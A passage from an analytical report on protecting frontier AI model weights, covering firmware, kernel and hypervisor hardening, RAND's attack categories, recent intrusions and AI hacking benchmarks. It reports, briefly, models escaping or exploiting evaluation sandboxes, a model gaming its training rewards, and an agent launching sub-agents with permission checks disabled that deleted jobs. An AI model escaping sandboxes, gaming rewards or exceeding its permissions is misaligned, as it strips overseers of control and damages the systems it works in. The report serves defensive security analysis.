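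Who can fix a layer also depends on whether the lab rents its machines. On rented machines, the cloud provider maintains the firmware and the hypervisor, and the lab usually chooses the operating system and everything above it. Some labs also use bare-metal machines, which run the lab's software without a hypervisor. This removes a layer that could have flaws, but if the lab owns the machines, it also has to maintain the firmware.

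In October 2026, Anthropic added platform security and the physical security of data centres to its roadmap, because both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal machines. Its job advertisement *Platform Hardware Security* is for an engineer to help build firmware, bootloaders (the programs that start an operating system) and attestation systems, which let a machine prove what software it is running.

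### Firmware that only its maker can fix

Each server in a cluster typically has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart or reinstall the server remotely. The accelerators also contain small control processors. According to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), NVIDIA puts 10 to 40 of these processors in each chipset and had shipped more than a billion of them by 2024. A cluster with 100,000 such chipsets would have one to four million control processors.

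Much of the firmware on these processors is closed, meaning only the maker has the source code. Outsiders can still test the finished program, and Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners to do some of this testing. But a lab that found a flaw this way couldn't repair it. The maker signs each version with a secret key, and the device won't run firmware without a valid signature, which blocks the lab's own fix along with any attacker's malicious version. The lab has to wait for the chip maker to write, test and sign an update, and sometimes for the server's manufacturer to approve it.

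Some firmware can't be updated. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a security processor inside NVIDIA's accelerators that starts as soon as the chip has power. It boots from read-only memory and must verify the other firmware before any of it runs. A flaw in the read-only code would remain for the life of the chip.

This makes start-up code one of the best places to use formal verification, and NVIDIA has used it there. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that NVIDIA wrote its unchangeable boot code in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language whose tools can prove that errors such as overflows never occur. NVIDIA also used SPARK for a separation kernel, a minimal program that divides the work on each control processor into isolated compartments.

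The proofs vary in strength. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* explains that NVIDIA proves its most critical components free of run-time errors. For root-of-trust code, which the device relies on to check everything else, NVIDIA also proves that the code meets its specification. AdaCore sells SPARK tools and has a commercial interest in publicizing NVIDIA's use of SPARK, but NVIDIA's engineers described the approach themselves at DEF CON, a security conference.

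They use SPARK only for selected modules, and those modules can call code in C or assembly. SPARK can prove that each call meets the C code's precondition, but the engineers have to test whether the C code then does its job. A hardware flaw can also make proven code insecure. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) describes two security testers who set out to attack NVIDIA's SPARK firmware and ended up attacking the design of the processor's instruction set instead.

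Outside the proved modules, accelerator firmware has common kinds of flaws. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* summarises an official bulletin on fourteen vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, in a desktop AI computer. Several were in firmware, including an invalid pointer, improper reuse of resources that could disclose information, and faulty control flow that could allow tampering. SPARK's proofs rule out invalid pointers, so the code with that flaw was presumably not in the proved modules. NVIDIA fixed all fourteen vulnerabilities in one update. Because the bulletin covers a desktop machine, it is evidence of the kinds of flaws that occur, but not of how many a training cluster has.

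### The Linux kernel and its drivers

Most large AI clusters run Linux. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk, June 2026) reports that the kernel had about 28 million lines of C code, including header files, and 114,000 lines of Rust. Rust made up about 0.4% of the two combined. The whole kernel had grown by 563,000 lines since the previous version, nearly five times the total amount of Rust in it.

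Drivers account for most of the kernel's size. The largest, AMD's graphics driver, has about 6.35 million lines and also controls AMD's AI accelerators. That count overstates how much there is to check, because much of the driver is machine-generated lists of hardware registers. Most drivers also load only when the matching hardware is present. A lab can go further and, without anyone's permission, build a kernel that leaves out every driver it doesn't use. Linux developers do some of this pruning for everyone, and removed more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code in version 7.1.

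The Linux kernel's maintainers decided in December 2025 that Rust was no longer an experiment, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025). Developers use it mostly for new drivers, including those for accelerators, networks and storage, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026). Desde Linux's *Rust is here to stay* reports that the maintainer responsible for graphics drivers plans to stop accepting new drivers written in C within about a year. Google had success with the same approach in Android, but a ban on new C drivers would not change the millions of lines in AMD's existing C driver.

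The Linux kernel's Rust code is growing fast from a very small base, but imported code can inflate the figures. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, daroc (2026) counted 23,163 lines of Rust in Linux 6.17 and 89,286 two versions later, though most of the increase was one imported library that helps to compile other Rust code. In the same discussion, Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, reported that the kernel's Rust had more than quadrupled in a year, excluding imported code.

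The most relevant Rust project for AI labs is Nova, a driver for NVIDIA's chips. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes a design for shared servers in which each virtual machine runs its own driver and the host runs only a small core. This leaves little software on the host that could crash and take down every virtual machine. NVIDIA engineers work on Nova. Courbot (2026), in *gpu*, made the driver warn developers when it leaves part of a firmware message unread, which strongly suggests a bug. A Claude-based review bot and a human reviewer both commented on these patches.

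Nova isn't ready to run a training cluster. In April 2026, Courbot was still waiting to add support for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The agenda for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop* listed CUDA, the NVIDIA platform that most AI software uses, as a topic for discussion. For now, labs with NVIDIA hardware depend on NVIDIA's older driver.

A lab has more freedom with the kernel than with firmware, because it can read the source code and patch its own copy on the day it finds a flaw. But its engineers have to carry each private patch over to every new version of the kernel until the maintainers accept a fix.

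### Verified isolation in Amazon's cloud

The best example of formal verification in commercial cloud infrastructure is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which isolates virtual machines on the same server from each other. Amazon Web Services (AWS) put it into general use in June 2026. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how AWS made the verification problem small enough to solve.

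AWS's hypervisor used to enforce isolation, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, which would have made it much harder to prove that isolation held. AWS moved the isolation code into a separate Rust component, the isolation engine, and changed the rest of the hypervisor so that it can no longer access customers' memory. The hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and what resources each one gets. For any operation that touches a virtual machine's data, it must send a request to the isolation engine, which checks the request before acting. If a bug makes the hypervisor request a forbidden operation, the engine should reject it.

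AWS's model and proof run to 330,000 lines. They show that the engine follows its specification, has no run-time or memory errors, and keeps each virtual machine's data private and unaltered. Privacy here means that if two machines look identical to an observer but contain different secrets, they must still look identical after any step the system takes. A program that wrote a 1 somewhere public only when a secret had a certain value would break this rule, because the observer could then tell the machines apart.

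Even simple behaviour needed detailed specification. For example, if a virtual processor sends the engine a request to switch that same processor on, the engine should return an error code and change nothing else in the system, because the processor must already be on to make the request. The formal statement of this is long because the engine has to pass several other checks first. To keep such proofs manageable, the developers avoided Rust's more advanced features.

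Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. That is generous, since the proof covers only one component of the hypervisor, and within it only the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Researchers at Columbia University had already built a system with proofs about virtual machines, which Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* also describes as a first. AWS's advance was to put a formally verified component on production servers and leave it on for every customer who uses them. AWS plans to extend the proofs and let outsiders inspect them and the source code.

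AWS has announced the engine only for servers with its Graviton5 chip, a general-purpose processor. Training runs on accelerators, so the announcement doesn't show that any lab's training cluster has this protection. A lab could still use Graviton5 servers for supporting jobs, such as storing the keys that unlock the weights.

Amazon Science credits custom proof automation and mentions no AI models. NVIDIA's use of SPARK also predates today's AI tools, since the company began investigating the language in 2018 (Ochem, 2020, *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra*). So some of the strongest protection in the lower layers came from specialists working for years on small pieces of code. AI that can write proofs might let a lab or its suppliers do the same for many more components, provided people can specify what those components should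 do.

### Containers, schedulers and machine-learning software

Memory errors matter less further up the software stack. Many container tools and some job schedulers are written in Go, which prevents most such errors. The remaining flaws tend to involve permissions. A scheduler can start programs on every machine in the cluster, so a missing permission check in a scheduler could be worse than a crash in a driver. The flaw Anthropic found in Temporal, which let users of one workspace delete jobs in another, was a permissions flaw. Translating such software into Rust would achieve little, and AI code review suits it better than fuzzing does.

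All the containers on a machine share one kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own. An attacker who gets into one container and has a working exploit for the kernel may therefore be able to reach all the others. How well containers protect a lab depends heavily on the security of the kernel's 28 million lines of code.

Researchers write machine-learning code in Python, which is memory-safe, but the frameworks pass the heavy calculations to C++ and accelerator code, which isn't. Fuzzing suits the C++ parts that read files and other outside data. Some dangers come from design rather than coding errors. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, can run commands when a program opens the file, so a malicious model file can take control without exploiting a memory error. Patching individual bugs doesn't solve this problem, but switching to a file format that can hold only numbers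 and labels does.

Of these programs, inference servers deserve the most attention because they take requests from outside while holding the weights in memory. The code that interprets those requests is usually a small part of the server, so it is a good candidate for heavy fuzzing or a rewrite in Rust.

Labs can change most of the software in these upper layers themselves. For the layers they can't change, the suppliers now have strong AI tools for finding bugs. The launch partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos Preview to search their own systems and open-source code. They included AWS, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power; NVIDIA and Broadcom, which make chips; and the Linux Foundation, which supports the development of Linux. These partners have the authority to fix many of the layers in the table.

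It is hard to tell how much this has improved cluster software, because Anthropic didn't break down the partners' findings by product in its May 2026 update. Some of the vulnerabilities may be in accelerator drivers or cloud hypervisors, but others are in software that no training cluster uses.

### What Anthropic does to its own systems

Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it said underpin much of the internet "and much of our own infrastructure". It has also committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future. Past and future scans together should cover a good part of the outside code it runs, although the commitment doesn't include packages it had already adopted but never scanned.

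A lab that scans its own dependencies is better off than other users of the same code because it can fix its own copy or remove the package without waiting for the maintainers. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the bugs Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic also hardened the systems it had built itself. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it moved quickly because Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers, the company was using far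 more AI agents internally, and its infrastructure was growing fast.

Few of the published results are about fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also retired old configurations and shared services. These changes limit what an attacker could do with a flaw that nobody has found yet.

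AI is used more directly to test isolation. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes where training and evaluation run. It also has pre-release models try to escape from its virtualization software so that it can patch the flaws they find. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic searched records of its own recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these compromised anything outside.

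The lab's own code changes faster than any other layer and may have had the least outside scrutiny. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. It traced one recurring training error to misconfigurations and found other problems in messy code that had built up. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and each environment must now meet an agreed specification. This work was more about training quality than security, but the same remedy would work for security. A lab can stop and rebuild its own code in a month, which it could not do with Linux or an accelerator's firmware.

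*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another incident, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old, neglected instructions, which no fuzzer would have flagged as a bug, made the agent start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm it.

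Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap, in part to avoid informing attackers about its protections. The August report lists ten controls on access to the weights, but ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. This may be sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how complete the controls are. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop state attackers who combine new zero-days. It expects the problem to grow as it adds computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others.

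### Stopping a training run to install a fix

Firmware and kernel fixes require restarts, which disrupt training. In a large run, thousands of accelerators work on one calculation and exchange results after every step. When one machine goes down, the others must wait until it returns or a spare replaces it. Operators therefore can't easily update the cluster a few machines at a time, as they might with web servers.

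Labs can stop the whole run and continue from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A lab that can lose three days of training this way can presumably also stop for a few hours to install an urgent security fix.

If a lab stopped its cluster for four hours every week to install routine updates, the cluster would be idle 2.4% of the time. On a $200 million training run, that would cost about $5 million. This is small compared with the value of the weights, but the lab would pay it on every run, whereas a theft might never happen.

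Engineers may worry more about what an update changes. A new driver or math library can change a run's speed or how it rounds numbers. If training then goes badly, engineers can't tell at first whether the update is the cause. This is a good reason to freeze software versions for a run that lasts months, but the frozen versions fall further behind on security fixes every week. Blocking outbound traffic makes the delay less dangerous, since an intruder who exploits an unpatched flaw still has to get the weights out.

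Better drivers could shorten some interruptions to training. Courbot's April patches make Nova leave an accelerator in a clean state when the driver unloads, because resetting the hardware isn't practical. Operators might then be able to load a corrected driver without restarting the whole server, though they would still have to pause the job using that accelerator.

### A small program around the weights

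Nobody will verify all of Linux soon, but a lab may not have to trust all of it to protect its weights. The lab could keep the weights encrypted in storage and in transit, and have one small program hold the key. The program would release the key only to a machine that had proved, through attestation, that it was running approved software. An attacker who took over a storage server would get only encrypted data they couldn't read.

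At the rate Google measured in Android's C and C++ code, the Linux kernel's 28 million lines would contain about 28,000 memory vulnerabilities, and a key-keeping program of 10,000 lines would contain about ten. The kernel's true rate could be quite different, but the ratio matters more than the exact counts. A program of 10,000 lines is also about the size of seL4, so proving it correct is feasible.

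Encryption stops protecting a model's weights once the model runs, because the accelerator has to compute on the decrypted values. The chip's firmware can then reach the weights, and on an ordinary server the driver and the kernel may be able to as well. A design like AWS's might exclude the kernel. A small isolation layer beneath the operating system would control access to memory, and the operating system would have to go through it for anything involving the weights. A lab would need this layer to cover the accelerators too, which would probably require the chip maker's help.

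A small program can also slow the theft of model weights. Anthropic limits how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and a limiter can be simple because it only has to count bytes. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limiter allows one megabyte per second, copying them out would take 23 days, during which the lab would have a good chance of noticing. Ordinary answers to users would still fit within the limit, which allows roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second. The limiter should run on separate hardware, because an attacker who controlled the machine it ran on could turn it off.

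Sabotage calls for a different check, such as testing whether a model's outputs really came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic had a prototype of such a test by October 2026. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless error. The test could reveal that somebody had swapped or altered a model even if the software running the model had many undiscovered flaws.

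All of this is easier for a finished model than for one in training. A finished model's weights stay the same, and only its answers have to leave the building. During training, the weights change at every step, huge checkpoints move around the cluster, and researchers keep changing the code that handles them. Thiergart argued in 2025 that extra complexity always gives attackers more to exploit, and listed building a radically simpler training system as an open research problem that labs needed to solve within one to two years. Anthropic has so far used its prototypes of isolated environments mainly to test how much productivity its staff would lose, and it plans to start with inference.

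## Threats to model weights that code hardening does not address

Even a flawless key-management program will release the key to a thief who has logged in as an authorised employee. The thief hasn't exploited any vulnerability in the program, so neither patching it nor proving it correct would have prevented the theft. RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal the weights, in nine categories. Flaws in code are the main problem in only some of those categories.

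### RAND's nine categories

RAND's researchers asked experts to estimate the chance that a single operation by each type of attacker would succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the highest score in each category, since an attacker can choose the easiest vector. The last column is this report's own judgement, based on which vectors each category contains.

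| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Effect of code hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Direct |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Partial |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Partial |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Partial |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Partial |
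| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Little |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Little |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Little |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Little |

Half of the 38 attack vectors are in the four categories where hardening does little. The experts also disagreed most about nontrivial access and about human, physical and supply-chain attacks, so the scores for most of those vectors are among the least certain.

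RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, so its scores are not the odds of stealing a frontier model. For most vectors, RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security, so a lab near SL3 should do better. But each score is for one operation. If a vector works 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

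RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark the discovery of individual zero-days, which it scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for opportunistic professionals. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, and after the AI searches of Firefox, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, both scores are probably too low for anyone who can get a strong model to search for zero-days.

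### Where hardening helps directly

"Running unauthorised code" means making a machine carry out an attacker's commands, usually through a software vulnerability. RAND divides this category by the vulnerabilities available to the attacker: those with a patch, those that a patch only partly fixes, a few zero-days, or many zero-days. Installing updates promptly deals with the first kind, and better patches deal with the second.

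RAND notes that an attacker with 50 zero-days can defeat monitoring software and modest layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two. States can also get zero-days that other people find. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find a vulnerability to tell the state before they tell the software's owner, so the Chinese government probably sees most of the zero-days reported from China before a patch exists.

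This makes a backlog of reports on unpatched flaws worth stealing. Anthropic alone had 4,458 such reports in November 2026. Memory-safe rewriting and formal verification protect better against this kind of attacker because they can remove flaws that nobody has listed.

### Where hardening helps in part

Attacks that undermine the access control system target the software and encryption that determine who has access. Code review and formal proofs can remove ordinary mistakes from this software, which is often small enough to justify the effort. But even flawless software fails if somebody steals the secret key it relies on. This category also includes deliberate backdoors, which attackers can disguise as innocent code.

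An attacker may instead get around the access controls through a wrong setting, an old login system or a less secure copy of the weights. AI can check configuration files and engineers can delete the old login code, but neither step protects a copy that a researcher left on a forgotten server. RAND's SL2 therefore calls for labs to monitor copies of the weights across their networks.

Code hardening addresses only part of the AI-specific category. Fuzzing and patching can remove flaws in machine-learning software, and a stronger sandbox limits the damage when a prompt causes a model to run harmful code. But model extraction and distillation, in which an attacker reconstructs or imitates a model from its answers, can work even when the software behaves as intended.

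Supply chain attacks reach a lab through its suppliers. A lab can scan third-party code and fix its own copy, but it has much less control over the equipment it buys and almost none over the internal systems of a vendor that holds its data.

### Where hardening does little

Stolen credentials let an attacker in as a legitimate user. Hardening still matters afterwards, because the attacker may need a software flaw to gain more permissions than the stolen account has. Physical security keys are more useful than better code against the initial theft, and RAND requires them for sensitive interactions at SL2 and above.

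Attackers can gain nontrivial access to data or networks through wiretaps, routes into isolated networks, and information that leaks from hardware, such as through electromagnetic signals. Careful programming can prevent some timing leaks, but it can't stop a chip from emitting signals. Physical attacks range from planting a small device, which RAND considers possible even for some amateurs, to armed break-ins and military takeover.

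"Human intelligence" includes bribery, extortion, planted employees, pressure on the organisation, and access that the organisation has approved. A verified program that correctly gives an authorised employee access will still do so if that employee has taken a bribe.

Nine of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for at least one category of state attacker. (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table lists nine.) Seven of the nine are physical, human or hardware-leak attacks. Code hardening therefore doesn't address many of the attacks that states can carry out but criminal gangs can't.

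### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems after running for less than twelve hours. The agents got in through flaws in third-party administration and sales software, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

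Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got in, but said the agents had reached only a limited set of information from IT, sales and human-resources systems. It said they did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

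The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral should have attempted it. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents also reached some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, but Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

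Code hardening could have helped here, since the agents got in through software flaws that the vendors might have found first with similar agents. But Anthropic depended on the vendors to find and fix those flaws. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting third-party applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone.

If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights also held. This is weaker evidence that the separation would hold against an attacker who stays hidden for months. Salary records and private messages could help a state decide which employees to deceive or bribe, so a break-in that does not reach the weights may still help someone steal them.

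### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Officials say the aim was to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises prosecutors' allegations against an OpenAI engineer. The company's staff found the device around 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 but had no permission to enter the room where staff found it. Security staff later found a similar device in a bag that prosecutors say belonged to the engineer. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept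 spoken communications. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone couldn't have collected terabytes of numbers, but it could have picked up the research methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such know-how. The experts they consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses, which include careless conversation, as highly feasible routes for every type of attacker, even amateurs.

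The public accounts don't suggest that the device depended on any flaw in OpenAI's software. Whatever the court decides about the engineer, someone seems to have hidden a recorder in a room used by the company's leaders, and people stopped it rather than better code.

No public account of either case reports that anyone took model weights. This is only slightly reassuring about state attackers, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

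### What the SL5 draft requires besides sound code

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes SL5 as a combination of cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets requirements for all four but leaves many ordinary controls for later versions.

The draft requires a lab to develop, train and internally run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the systems that handle weights must be in separate "weight enclaves". An enclave may run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. AI models that write and run their own experiments do so elsewhere on the isolated network.

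Hardware must limit how fast data leaves an enclave, so that copying a model out is impractically slow. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. To stay under the limit, a lab could send out only a model's final answers, without its reasoning text. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

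Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously obstruct that work.

The draft's requirements for buildings draw on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Protected areas need interlocking doors, alarms and shielding against electronic signals, and they generally can't have windows. The draft forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones in these areas. The racks that hold the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. These rules apply wherever a system can reach protected information over the network. An executive meeting room with no such connection could be outside the protected area, so a lab would need separate rules about what people may discuss there.

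Accelerators have to protect model weights even if an attacker controls the host server. They must be able to block the server's access to their memory, encrypt data moving between chips, and prove which firmware they are running. Such chips would make a lab less dependent on the security of Linux. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also favours hardware-enforced protection, because it would greatly reduce what an attacker can target.

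Current chips don't adequately protect model weights. In NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a secure area of the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't design their chips to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine several authorised operations to leak data. Checking each piece of code separately would not prevent this.

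The lab assigns everyone who works there one of five sensitivity levels. Employees fill in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the lab interviews both the candidates for the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At least two authorised people must be present in protected areas at all times, and two people must approve critical operations on the weights. A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

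The draft also requires staff to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery and to look for counterfeit parts. Data from outside, including code, must stay in a separate area until it has been screened for hidden attacks. It could include code designed to mislead the AI systems that review or harden software, so AI-driven hardening gives attackers a new target. Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's best detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

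RAND's SL5 list requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND adds layers because it expects the strongest attackers to have many zero-days. A lab that follows this advice plans for some of its software to fail, however well it has been hardened.

### Whether attackers simply switch routes

An attacker who can't find a usable vulnerability may try another way in. If attackers always succeed at this, hardening changes only how they steal weights. RAND's scores partly support this objection for state attackers. Even if hardening eliminated every way of running unauthorised code, an OC4 operation would still have at least one vector with a better than 80% chance of success in each of four other categories. An OC5 operation would have at least one in each of seven other categories.

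Weaker attackers have fewer alternatives. Of the 15 vectors in the human, physical and nontrivial-access categories, OC2 attackers score above 1 only on planting a device. Their best remaining option is to deceive employees, for which RAND gives them a 4.

States can use the other routes, but these take more effort and carry more risk than a remote attack. A remote attacker can work from home, fail repeatedly without being arrested, and use the same exploit against several labs. A bribe works on one person at one lab, who may report it. Planting an employee takes time, because the candidate must get hired and then gain access. In the OpenAI case, the device lasted about two days and the arrest came less than two weeks later.

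RAND asked its experts to account for such costs and risks. For OC4 attackers, they gave individual zero-days a 5, bribery and extortion a 4, and planted employees a 3. For OC5 attackers, they gave all three a 5. So fixing software flaws should make theft harder for a routine state operation, but may make little difference to a top-priority one. Fixing them is still valuable, because even the strongest states run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a lab that only those operations can defeat will face far fewer serious attempts.

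Hardening can also interrupt an attack that began some other way. Suppose a thief has to get in, gain more permissions and then copy the weights out. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 51% of the time. If hardening cuts the chance of gaining permissions to 20%, the attack's chance of success falls to about 13%. But if the thief can instead get those permissions from a bribed administrator 60% of the time, the attack succeeds about 38% of the time. In this invented example, switching to bribery cancels about two-thirds of the benefit of hardening.

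Hardening code will force attackers to use slower, riskier methods only if the lab also guards against employees being deceived by email or phone. Attackers can do this cheaply from another country, and AI may be making it easier. If a lab fixed its code but let staff log in with only a password, attackers would probably try to trick staff into revealing their passwords long before they tried bribery or burglary.

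## Whether defenders can finish before attackers improve

Hardening software takes between a few hours and several years, depending on the method and who owns the code. Attackers' models improve in the meantime, and in 2026 they improved faster than the people who test them expected.

### AI in simulated break-ins

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps on about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

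AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI planted a weak path in earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted path and follows many recommended defensive practices. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

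*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test, a cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to withstand models for much longer.

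A real lab would be a harder target in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which normally make it refuse such work. The test is good evidence that a model can get through a fairly well-built network on its own, but it doesn't show whether the model could do so without setting off alarms.

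RAND's attacker categories depend partly on budget. At $168 for a median run, an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for five runs, and an OC2 professional with $10,000 could pay for nearly 60. Both could afford this kind of attack, but they lack a model this capable that will do what they ask.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR's estimate that AI's software-engineering ability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. AISI considers its own cyber estimates consistent with that rate. The trend is hard to measure because the tests keep becoming too easy. AISI's researchers said that without a cap on the number of tokens, models would succeed so often that the researchers could no longer calculate a reliable estimate.

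### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their users, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Nobody can do this reliably for an open-weight model, because people can download it, run it privately and often remove its refusal training.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders.

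AISI doesn't predict that open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the gap between open-weight and leading closed models did hold, open-weight models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. Open-weight models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would arrive between about March and June 2027. Anthropic's deadline for hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027.

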